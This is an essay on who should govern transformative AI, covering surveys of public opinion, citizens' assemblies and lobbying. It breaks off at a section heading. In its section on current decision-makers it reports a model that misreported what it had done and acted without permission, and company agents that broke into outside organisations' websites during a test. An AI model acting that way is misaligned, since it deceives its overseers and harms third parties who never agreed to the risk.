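# Public understanding, political engagement and elite capture in the governance of transformative AI

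## Who decides about advanced AI, and the argument for public involvement

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, public institutions, company policies and informal habits that shape how people build and use AI systems. Since the early 2020s a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, have built the most capable systems, usually faster than legislatures could write rules for them. Many researchers expect later systems to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and people disagree about who should steer that change. Some think informed citizens should, by voting and organising with help from independent scientists. Others would leave most of it to specialists, or to the companies that know the technology best. The dispute is partly moral, about who is entitled to decide, and partly factual, about what citizens know, how politicians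 behave and how much political influence money can buy.

### Transformative AI, frontier AI and superintelligence

"Transformative AI" picks out a kind of AI by its effect on the world, whatever its design. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can satisfy in any of three ways:

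- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the driver, as an AI-centred technology for surveillance or warfare might be.

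Karnofsky called even this version far from precise, and later definitions are not much more precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One refers to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power without defining "radical". Another covers AI that goes beyond narrow tasks but falls short of superintelligence, whereas Karnofsky's definition includes superintelligence. This ambiguity matters for politics because, if AI counts as transformative by its effects, people can be sure that it qualifies only after those effects have occurred. A government that waited for agreement would be writing rules for a change that had already happened.

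Frontier AI is easier to define. It means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, explains in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) that a general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks instead of one function. The frontier moves whenever a company releases something better, and companies apply the word to themselves, as OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, did in its November 2026 launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A law on frontier models therefore needs a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

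Superintelligence is a more demanding standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Karnofsky, defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has collected more than 70,000 signatures on a statement calling for a prohibition, for now, on building it. According to the statement's preamble, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade.

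Not every frontier model is transformative, and AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as a whole, but is still worse than people at many other things. A public that watched only for superintelligence could therefore miss most of the decisions to be made.

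### Who makes the decisions now

In late September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI judged the model by its own standard, using its own tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

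This decision was cautious but short-lived. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched products in the past, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the launch came days before Anthropic was due to make its stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The few people who judged whether the model was safe enough were therefore deciding under commercial pressure. That doesn't prove they were wrong to release it, and the company had spent part of the interval strengthening its safeguards.

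OpenAI also graded the danger of its own product, using its Preparedness Framework, an internal scale for hazardous capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the same cybersecurity rating, along with "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement.

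Decisions about internal testing, like decisions about release, can affect people outside an AI company. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. Mint reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites by similar, less extensive means. Many of the publicly known incidents involved models that OpenAI never meant to release. Customers can decline a product, but these organisations were affected by a testing decision they had no part in.

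Company leaders choose what to train, how to test it, when to release it and to whom. Investors pay for the computing power and the staff, and can push for speed or caution through boards and funding terms. Ministers and officials (in the United States, the president and the federal agencies) buy AI for government use, write detailed rules under existing laws, enforce them and negotiate with other governments. Legislators can pass new laws, at both the national and regional levels in a federal country. American companies have an interest in preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, because one lenient rule would spare them many stricter ones. Courts decide what the laws mean, whether they are constitutional and who pays for harm, but only when someone brings a case, usually long after the event.

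Timing gives AI companies much of their power. A firm can train, test and ship a model in the months that a legislature needs to hold hearings, so companies nearly always decide first and public bodies react. OpenAI has begun to let outsiders watch earlier in the process. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as groups it has invited to independently evaluate its models' alignment (how well they do what people want of them), its safeguards and its monitoring.

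### The argument in five premises

The argument for giving the public a larger part in all this has five premises. A serious doubt attaches to each.

1. Decisions about advanced AI affect everyone, so a few people should not take them alone. Yet appointed specialists set interest rates and approve medicines, which also affect everyone, and most people accept that.
2. Citizens can understand enough to judge these decisions, with help from independent science. The subject is technical and changes monthly, and since a single vote almost never decides anything, many people will sensibly not bother to study it, a choice that political scientists call rational ignorance.
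3. Concern about AI can become votes and organised pressure. A person may worry about AI and still vote on prices, immigration or party loyalty.
4. Politicians respond to that pressure. They may answer it with speeches and leave the substance to donors and lobbyists.
5. Without public pressure, a small interested group decides. Such a group may decide well, as a company does when it withholds an unreliable model, and an angry public may decide badly.

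The argument for public involvement combines a moral claim, that a few people should not decide alone, with several factual claims, and it needs all of them. If politicians ignored voters on AI, even well-informed and well-organised citizens might still change nothing. Public involvement might still be a right if insiders could be trusted to act for everyone, but it would no longer be urgent.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, makes most of this argument ("normies" is slang for people outside the field). The researchers and donors who first worried about catastrophic risks from AI preferred to deal privately with executives and policymakers. According to the essay, this left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals have filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in the essay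 that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. This evidence is thin because it is a diagnosis after the fact, mostly from people who organise for a living. The essay also concedes that no hard numbers show that a broader movement would make AI rules easier to pass.

The insiders were discreet because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build the technology they were warning about. Transformer grants that this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, may make poor policy and push catastrophic risk off the agenda. He thinks the safety community's best assets are the credibility of its experts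 and a vague public sympathy for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could lose both. He also acknowledges a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution to it.

Leicht's objection is strong against anyone who wants a mass movement as a means to a particular safety policy, which is largely how Transformer's essay presents such a movement. It is weaker against the democratic claim. On that view, if citizens care more about jobs, surveillance and their children than about extinction, those concerns belong on the agenda in their own right, and specialists who want different priorities have to persuade the public. Some supporters of public involvement therefore want pressure behind a policy they have already chosen, while others want the public to choose the policy.

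The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a ban on superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It gives no test for either condition. Public buy-in could mean a run of favourable polls, a referendum or an act of parliament, and each would give the decision to different people.

### How opinion reaches the law

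Public opinion has no force by itself, but elections give it some. A voter casts one vote on many issues at once, so a view about AI influences the result only if it matters enough to the voter compared with the other issues. Political scientists call this issue salience, and the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026 offer a recent test of it. Between elections, people can write to their representatives, protest, strike or sue. They can also put pressure on companies directly, since companies depend on their customers, workers and investors.

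Companies, unions and charities lobby legislators and officials directly, both in election years and between them. They apply pressure, but they also provide information that a small legislative staff may badly need. Some groups spend money on elections too. Transformer notes that venture capitalists and AI executives back a network called Leading the Future, which works through super PACs. These American committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policy made while voters are paying no attention, and argues that this is when organised business has the most influence. The extreme case is elite capture, in which a small powerful group takes over decisions meant for the whole public.

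Expert advice to citizens and lawmakers often takes the form of a scientific assessment, which summarises what experts know, agree on and dispute without recommending policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is one such assessment, with more than 100 contributing experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The UN General Assembly appointed a separate 40-member scientific panel in February 2026. *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) describes that panel's mandate as producing an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Its findings change what a company does only if a legislator,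 an official, a judge or the company itself acts on them.

Opinion, lobbying and advice can become binding through law, which also affects what the public can learn about AI. Much of what outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults comes from OpenAI, whose head of safety systems described them to reporters. A law requiring companies to publish their test results would give voters and scientists that kind of information even when a company would rather withhold it.

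## What the public knows and thinks about AI

The argument for public involvement depends on citizens being able to understand AI well enough to judge the decisions that companies and governments make about it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and accounts of them often fail to distinguish four things: whether people have heard of AI, whether they use it, whether they know how it works and what it can do, and what they want the government to do about it. One doesn't necessarily imply another. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may have firm views on whether the police should use facial recognition.

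### Hearing about AI, using it and understanding it

Nearly everyone in the United States has heard of AI. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026. Its report, *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, June 2026), shows that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard "a lot", up from 26% in 2022.

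Use is harder to measure, because the result depends on what the pollster counts. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 49% of adults said they ever use chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The 2024 figure, from a slightly different question, was 33%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at almost the same time, from 17 February to 20 March, but asked how often they had used or interacted with "artificial intelligence" in the past month. Only 16% said never (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some people are also unsure whether they use AI, such as the one in ten Pew respondents who didn't know whether they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

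Neither Pew nor Annenberg tested what people know about AI. Pew came closest by asking which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Only 18% of adults said they were extremely or very confident in using a chatbot, but they were rating their own skill, and using a chatbot doesn't teach people how its developers trained it or what it might do with access to a bank's computers. Many people admit to gaps in their knowledge when a poll lets them answer "not sure". In June 2026, a third of Americans were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

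The closest thing to a test of public knowledge about AI is a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) as a feared consequence of AI. About 23% got all three right. These questions measure attention to the news more than understanding of the technology, and some wrong answers were probably careless, since 39% of respondents failed a separate check on whether they were reading the questions. Even so, few of these people could judge a company's safety tests without help.

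### What Americans want done about it

Many more people have opinions about AI than know much about it. In Pew's February survey, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 19% thought the pace about right and 16% were not sure. Majorities also distrusted each of the institutions that now share control of the technology: 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

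The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of respondents said too little and 8% said too much. Too little was the answer of 77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans and even 43% of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. When Annenberg repeated the question with 1,320 people in June and July, 68% said too little, a change well within the margin of error.

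"Too little" is an easy answer because respondents didn't have to name a rule or accept a trade-off. When Annenberg asked something closer to a real decision, whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third gave no answer. Only 1% had been unsure whether the government was doing enough. The questionnaire may have offered "not sure" more prominently in one case than in the other, but it is also likely that people know they want more regulation and haven't thought about who should do it. This matters for the dispute over preemption, which is about who should regulate.

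Pew has the longest-running survey series on how people feel about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. On 22–28 June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% more excited, compared with 37% and 18% in November 2021 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Pew reworded the question after 2021, so the 2021 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. But the share who were more concerned also rose under the new wording, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer.

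Nearly all of the rise in concern happened in the months after ChatGPT's release. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even though the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48% over those three years and the share using ChatGPT more than doubled.

### Whether voters need to know more

The economist Anthony Downs explained rational ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a voter would gain *B* if the better candidate won and has a probability *p* of casting the deciding vote, and that studying the candidates' policies takes time and effort worth *C*. Studying is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than *C*. If better AI policy were worth $10,000 to the voter and the chance of casting the deciding vote were one in ten million, the expected gain would be a tenth of a cent.

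Downs's calculation assumes that voters count only their own gain. A voter who cared about a $1,000 gain for each of 300 million people would expect a benefit of $30,000 at the same odds, and so would have a good reason to become informed. People also learn about AI because their job requires it or because it interests them. Downs's argument explains why most people don't study AI policy, but it doesn't show that they are unable to.

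*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. People had heard of the European Union's planned AI law mainly if they were interested in AI and had looked for information about it. Support for legal requirements was much more closely linked to whether they thought the EU's plans were adequate, and to their politics. The researchers used a Bayesian network, which maps how answers help to predict one another, and ruled out some directions of influence in advance. This method shows how beliefs are related but can't prove that one caused another.

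Companies and scientists who meet public resistance often assume that people would change their minds if they knew the facts. Sociologists call this the deficit model, usually as a criticism. The classic case against it is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 dropped radioactive caesium on the fells, officials told the farmers that restrictions on selling their sheep would last about three weeks. The restrictions lasted for years. The forecast was wrong partly because the scientists had relied on data from lowland clay soils. The farmers distrusted the experts because they had seen them make mistakes.

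The evidence for the deficit model is mixed on AI. People who use AI view it more favorably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that, in a summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education, income and other differences. Once they accounted for use, how much people had *heard* about AI made no difference. But the influence may run the other way, since people who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it.

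Heavy users also keep most of their specific worries. They were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to personal privacy (69% and 68%), and 63% of them still said the government had done too little. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30, who use AI the most, expected it to harm society, compared with 37% of people over 50. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly. A public education campaign might produce more confident users, but there is little reason to think it would end the demand for rules.

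The political scientist Arthur Lupia has argued that voters can often make decisions without knowing the details. In 1988 Californians faced five complicated and competing ballot measures on insurance reform. Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and found that those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like the well informed. Such a cue works when voters have a fairly accurate idea of what the source wants and whether it knows the subject.

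Voters have few cues about what to think of AI. They distrust the government and AI companies, and the parties have not yet taken clearly opposed sides. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump, 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest figure for any issue.

Even so, party cues may be starting to form. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency changed parties in between, so many respondents were probably giving their opinion of the president. That opinion can help voters choose a party, but it is a poor guide to whether a company has tested its model properly. Scientists with no stake in the outcome could provide a better cue if voters knew who they were.

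### A choice experiment in seven countries

Ordinary polls let people ask for more safety without giving anything up. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between two policies that may differ in several features at once. Researchers assign the features at random, so they can compare how often people pick policies with and without a given feature and treat the difference as that feature's effect.

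Lundgren and Tallberg ran theirs in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 people in each country. Every proposal for regulating AI combined three choices:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
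- it would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents first read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in one area of life (the workplace, policing or warfare). They then compared three pairs of proposals for that area, chose one from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. They did the same for the other two areas, in random order, making nine choices in all.

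People had to choose one of two proposals, so proposals with a feature that nobody cared about would win half the time. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. That gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. This implies that safety won about three times in five when it competed directly with innovation. People also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly.

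Preferences differed between countries. Support for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Its lead in China was too small to rule out chance, and Lundgren and Tallberg describe its lead in India the same way in their supplementary material. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority, those in Brazil leaned slightly toward self-regulation by firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents in the two leading AI powers were also the least keen on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

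People who answered all three factual questions correctly preferred government to firms more strongly than everyone else did, but their preference for safety over innovation was about the same. If ignorance were driving the demand for safety, that demand should have been weaker among the better informed. This comparison is only suggestive, because Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned it and their test was so short. People's views of how risky AI is mattered more than their knowledge, and left-right ideology had little effect. Well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers still leaned toward safety, but by 8.5 points less than people with none of those advantages.

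"People's safety against AI harms" is easy to want when no proposal in the experiment mentions a drawback, such as a medical tool arriving two years late. Randomly varying the proposals can't correct this weakness. The researchers also recruited online and reached few people with little schooling, especially in the UK, India and South Africa.

Other surveys suggest that Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Pew found lower levels of concern in many of the 24 other countries it polled. Respondents in both Sweden and the United States were hopeful about AI in medicine. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that 82.6% of the 1,026 Swedes surveyed expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs. Medicine was also the only one of 13 areas in which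 more of Annenberg's American respondents expected good than harm.

### Where the public and the forecasters disagree

People can want sensible things and still misjudge how much time they have to get them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The table combines answers from April and May 2026, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with one from May and June, reported in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

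| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 35% | 62% | 70% |
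| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Task lengths here mean the time a human expert would need. On the scale of importance, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. AI at least as important as agriculture would easily count as transformative.

The public's forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other. When the April survey opened, the best AI system could manage software tasks of an hour and a half. The typical member of the public expected that to double to three hours by the end of the year, but then to take another decade or so to reach eight. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR, which measures this, credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with three hours and six minutes. That already exceeded the public's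 forecast for December and was close to the experts'. Success at software tasks may not carry over to other work, and the experts could also be wrong about 2030. But if they are even roughly right, the public will have several fewer years to prepare than it expects.

The public is therefore more pessimistic about AI than specialists are, but expects less of it, including fewer disasters. These attitudes are more compatible than they seem, because people worry mostly about harms that would affect their daily lives. Annenberg's respondents most expected harm to personal privacy, children's safety online and jobs. AI could cause these harms without becoming much more powerful.

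The gap between specialists and the public may be wider than the table suggests. The institute drew its public group largely from especially engaged participants in earlier research, then reweighted their answers to match the population. In that group, 42% expected AI's effect to be positive. In Pew's random sample, only 16% expected a positive effect on society over the same 20 years, though Pew also offered the answer "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose.

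Not every difference between the two groups is an error by the public. People who follow the field closely have an advantage in predicting when AI will manage an eight-hour task, which is a question of fact. But whether the overall effect will be "positive" depends partly on how someone weighs faster research against lost jobs or weaker friendships, and knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority on that judgment.

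### Whether these are real opinions

Political scientists have doubted for decades that survey answers always reflect real opinions. Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people who were asked the same policy questions years apart changed sides almost at random. George Bishop and colleagues later asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. People might well be making up answers to be polite when surveyed about a subject as new and technical as AI.

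Poll results on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, vary widely, which supports the sceptics. In early March 2026 the polling company Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). At about the same time, Annenberg found 49% opposed. Almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side, while 30% of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed the idea. A Politico poll found more support than opposition, by 37% to 28%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

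Still, the reaction to the price is evidence that people thought about their answers, because people who answer at random don't become steadily less keen as the price rises. On broader questions, different wordings also give similar majorities. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* summarises a Fox News poll in which 60% of voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, close to Pew's 63%. The middle answer varied more with the wording. A third of Fox's respondents thought the pace was about right, compared with 19% of Pew's, who could also say they were not sure.

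Converse's own test, asking the same people again, gives a fairly reassuring result. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer and calculated how closely their two answers matched, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The score was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI. So people were nearly as consistent about the future of AI as about their own behaviour in the last month, although the first figure leaves out 152 people, presumably because they were unsure at least once. Annenberg gives no such figure for the question about regulation. The overall percentages on that question held steady, but individuals may have switched sides in both directions.

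In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety was about as strong in people's first set of choices as in their last, and slightly stronger among those who had passed the attention check. The preference for government over firms grew by three or four percentage points after the first set, which is about the size of that preference on average. Many people seem to have arrived with a view on what AI policy should achieve, but to have worked out who should be in charge of it while answering the questions.

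Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, the only sharp change of opinion in the Annenberg surveys. Views on regulation and on AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same four months. Protesters had been rallying against data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. It looks as though people were reacting to news about something that might be built near their homes, rather than holding unstable opinions.

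## Whether the public should decide, and what citizens' assemblies add

Surveys show that most people want safer AI and more regulation, but a majority in a poll has no automatic right to get its way. Someone can think the public is right about AI and still prefer to leave the decisions to specialists, or think the public is badly informed and still believe it should make them. Polling can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what gives anyone the right to decide.

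### The claim to a say

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now". They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore objected that society appears in the statement only once, as a beneficiary. Her objection rests on three premises.

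One argument for letting the public decide is that people whom others put at grave risk have a claim to a say. A broader version, which philosophers call the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Nozick showed that this is too broad with the example of a woman who has four suitors. Her choice of husband will deeply affect all four, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Limiting the principle to grave risk avoids this problem, because the woman is deciding about her own life, whereas a company that trained a dangerous system would be risking other people's lives. But an AI catastrophe could cross borders, so even under the narrower principle Kenyans would have as good a claim as Californians, and no existing electorate includes both.

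The second premise is that nobody may presume the public's consent. A surgeon can presume that an unconscious patient agrees to an urgent operation, because she can't ask and the answer is fairly obvious. Companies and governments can ask people about AI, and most Americans surveyed think it is moving too fast. But if every individual had to consent, one refusal could stop any dam or airport. Consent to a shared risk therefore has to be collective, given through a procedure that the losers can accept as fair. This weakens the requirement of consent, because the outvoted minority still faces a risk it refused.

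The third premise is that AI companies have no mandate. Nobody elected their executives, who answer to boards and investors, and legislators have barely begun to decide what an AI company may train. One objection is that nobody elected the local baker either, and that a business in a free country needs only to obey the law. But legislators have long regulated bakeries, and through them the public has accepted the risks of bread.

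These premises make a good case that somebody accountable to the public should authorise the risk, but they don't show that the public should decide directly. An elected legislature that heard only from specialists and then passed a careful licensing law could satisfy all three.

People who want more than that usually add that the public no longer trusts its legislators. Kris Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) points to Americans' low confidence in the federal government and technology executives. Rose, who works on AI at IBM, thinks consulting the public would ease its anxiety and boost adoption of AI. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* likewise warns of a backlash if people have no part in the decisions. This commitment to consultation is weaker than it sounds, because a company that consults people to speed up adoption has little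 reason to listen if they ask it to stop.

### Competence and the diversity of large groups

The philosopher Jason Brennan made the best-known case against leaving such decisions to voters in *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins with a jury that ignores the evidence, or convicts a man because it dislikes him. Hardly anyone thinks the defendant must accept that verdict, since he could lose his liberty. Brennan generalises this into a "competence principle", under which it is wrong to force high-stakes decisions on people if the group that made them was incompetent or decided in bad faith. He thinks most electorates resemble the bad jury. He instead defends epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. One version would give extra votes to people who passed a test.

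Brennan's argument and the argument for a public say both start from the idea that people put at risk have a claim against those who endanger them. Brennan thinks they are owed a competent decision, while Landemore thinks they are owed a share in making it. A company that secretly took a reckless gamble would violate both claims.

One objection to epistocracy is that people who know more also tend to be richer, and may want different things from other people. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, well-paid professionals put less weight on safety than others did. Brennan answers that statisticians could correct for income and other differences by estimating how the whole population would vote if it were better informed. That would give a lot of power to whoever designed the statistical model.

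Landemore replies more boldly in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large, diverse group can judge better than a small group of abler people. She draws on simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which artificial problem-solvers, each with its own search method, looked for the highest point in a landscape. The best solvers had similar methods and got stuck in the same places. Members of a randomly chosen team got stuck in different places, so one could often carry on where another had stopped.

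Page also uses a simple identity to show how diversity helps when people estimate a number. If *c* is the average of the group's guesses *s* and the true value is *θ*, then:

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*s* − *θ*)² − average of (*s* − *c*)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 15. Their average is 9, which is closer than any single guess, because the high guess offsets the low ones. If they had guessed 15, 16 and 17, the average would be 16 and the group would do little better than its typical member.

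So diversity helps only if people err in different directions, and on AI they sometimes don't. The typical member of the public expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks years later than experts do, and adding more people who share that view wouldn't correct it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has also argued that Hong and Page's theorem proves much less about real groups than its admirers claim. Landemore's argument is more convincing about finding problems than about estimating probabilities, since a nurse, a lorry driver and a translator may each notice a harm that computer scientists would miss.

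### Speed, polarisation and the wrong target

Even a wise public may decide too slowly, and Landemore accepts much of this objection. If there were several years, she would hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one, but she doubts there is time. She therefore proposes three stages. First, AI chatbots would question hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. Online discussions between people would then test and revise the draft. Citizens' assemblies and referendums would follow if time allowed.

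The first stage would be fast because OpenAI, Google and Meta already have the users, but it would also put these companies in charge of a consultation about their own powers. Landemore cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison. A model that summarised humanity's answers might distort them in the same direction. She concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy.

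Another answer to the problem of speed is to set limits beforehand. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, the blogger Xiyue (2026) suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, when there may be no time to consult anyone, and another could judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. This seems right for foreseeable emergencies, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but it helps less with kinds of danger that nobody has thought of.

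The pace of AI isn't fixed, either. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. On this view, the companies need reassurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang want independent inspectors to check what the companies are doing, and a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments to act as a witness that all sides can believe.

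The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If one country valued winning the race at 5, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. It is also unclear why Beijing would trust an international assembly more than the inspectors' own reports.

Another fear is that mass politics would make AI a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States, or would focus on the wrong risk. Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident was popular, but the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that it caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. Public pressure on AI could similarly stop something visible while a greater danger continued. Experts and officials also misjudge risks, as the 2008 financial crisis showed, but replacing a regulator is easier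 than persuading an angry public that it is wrong.

### A vote on a small chance of catastrophe

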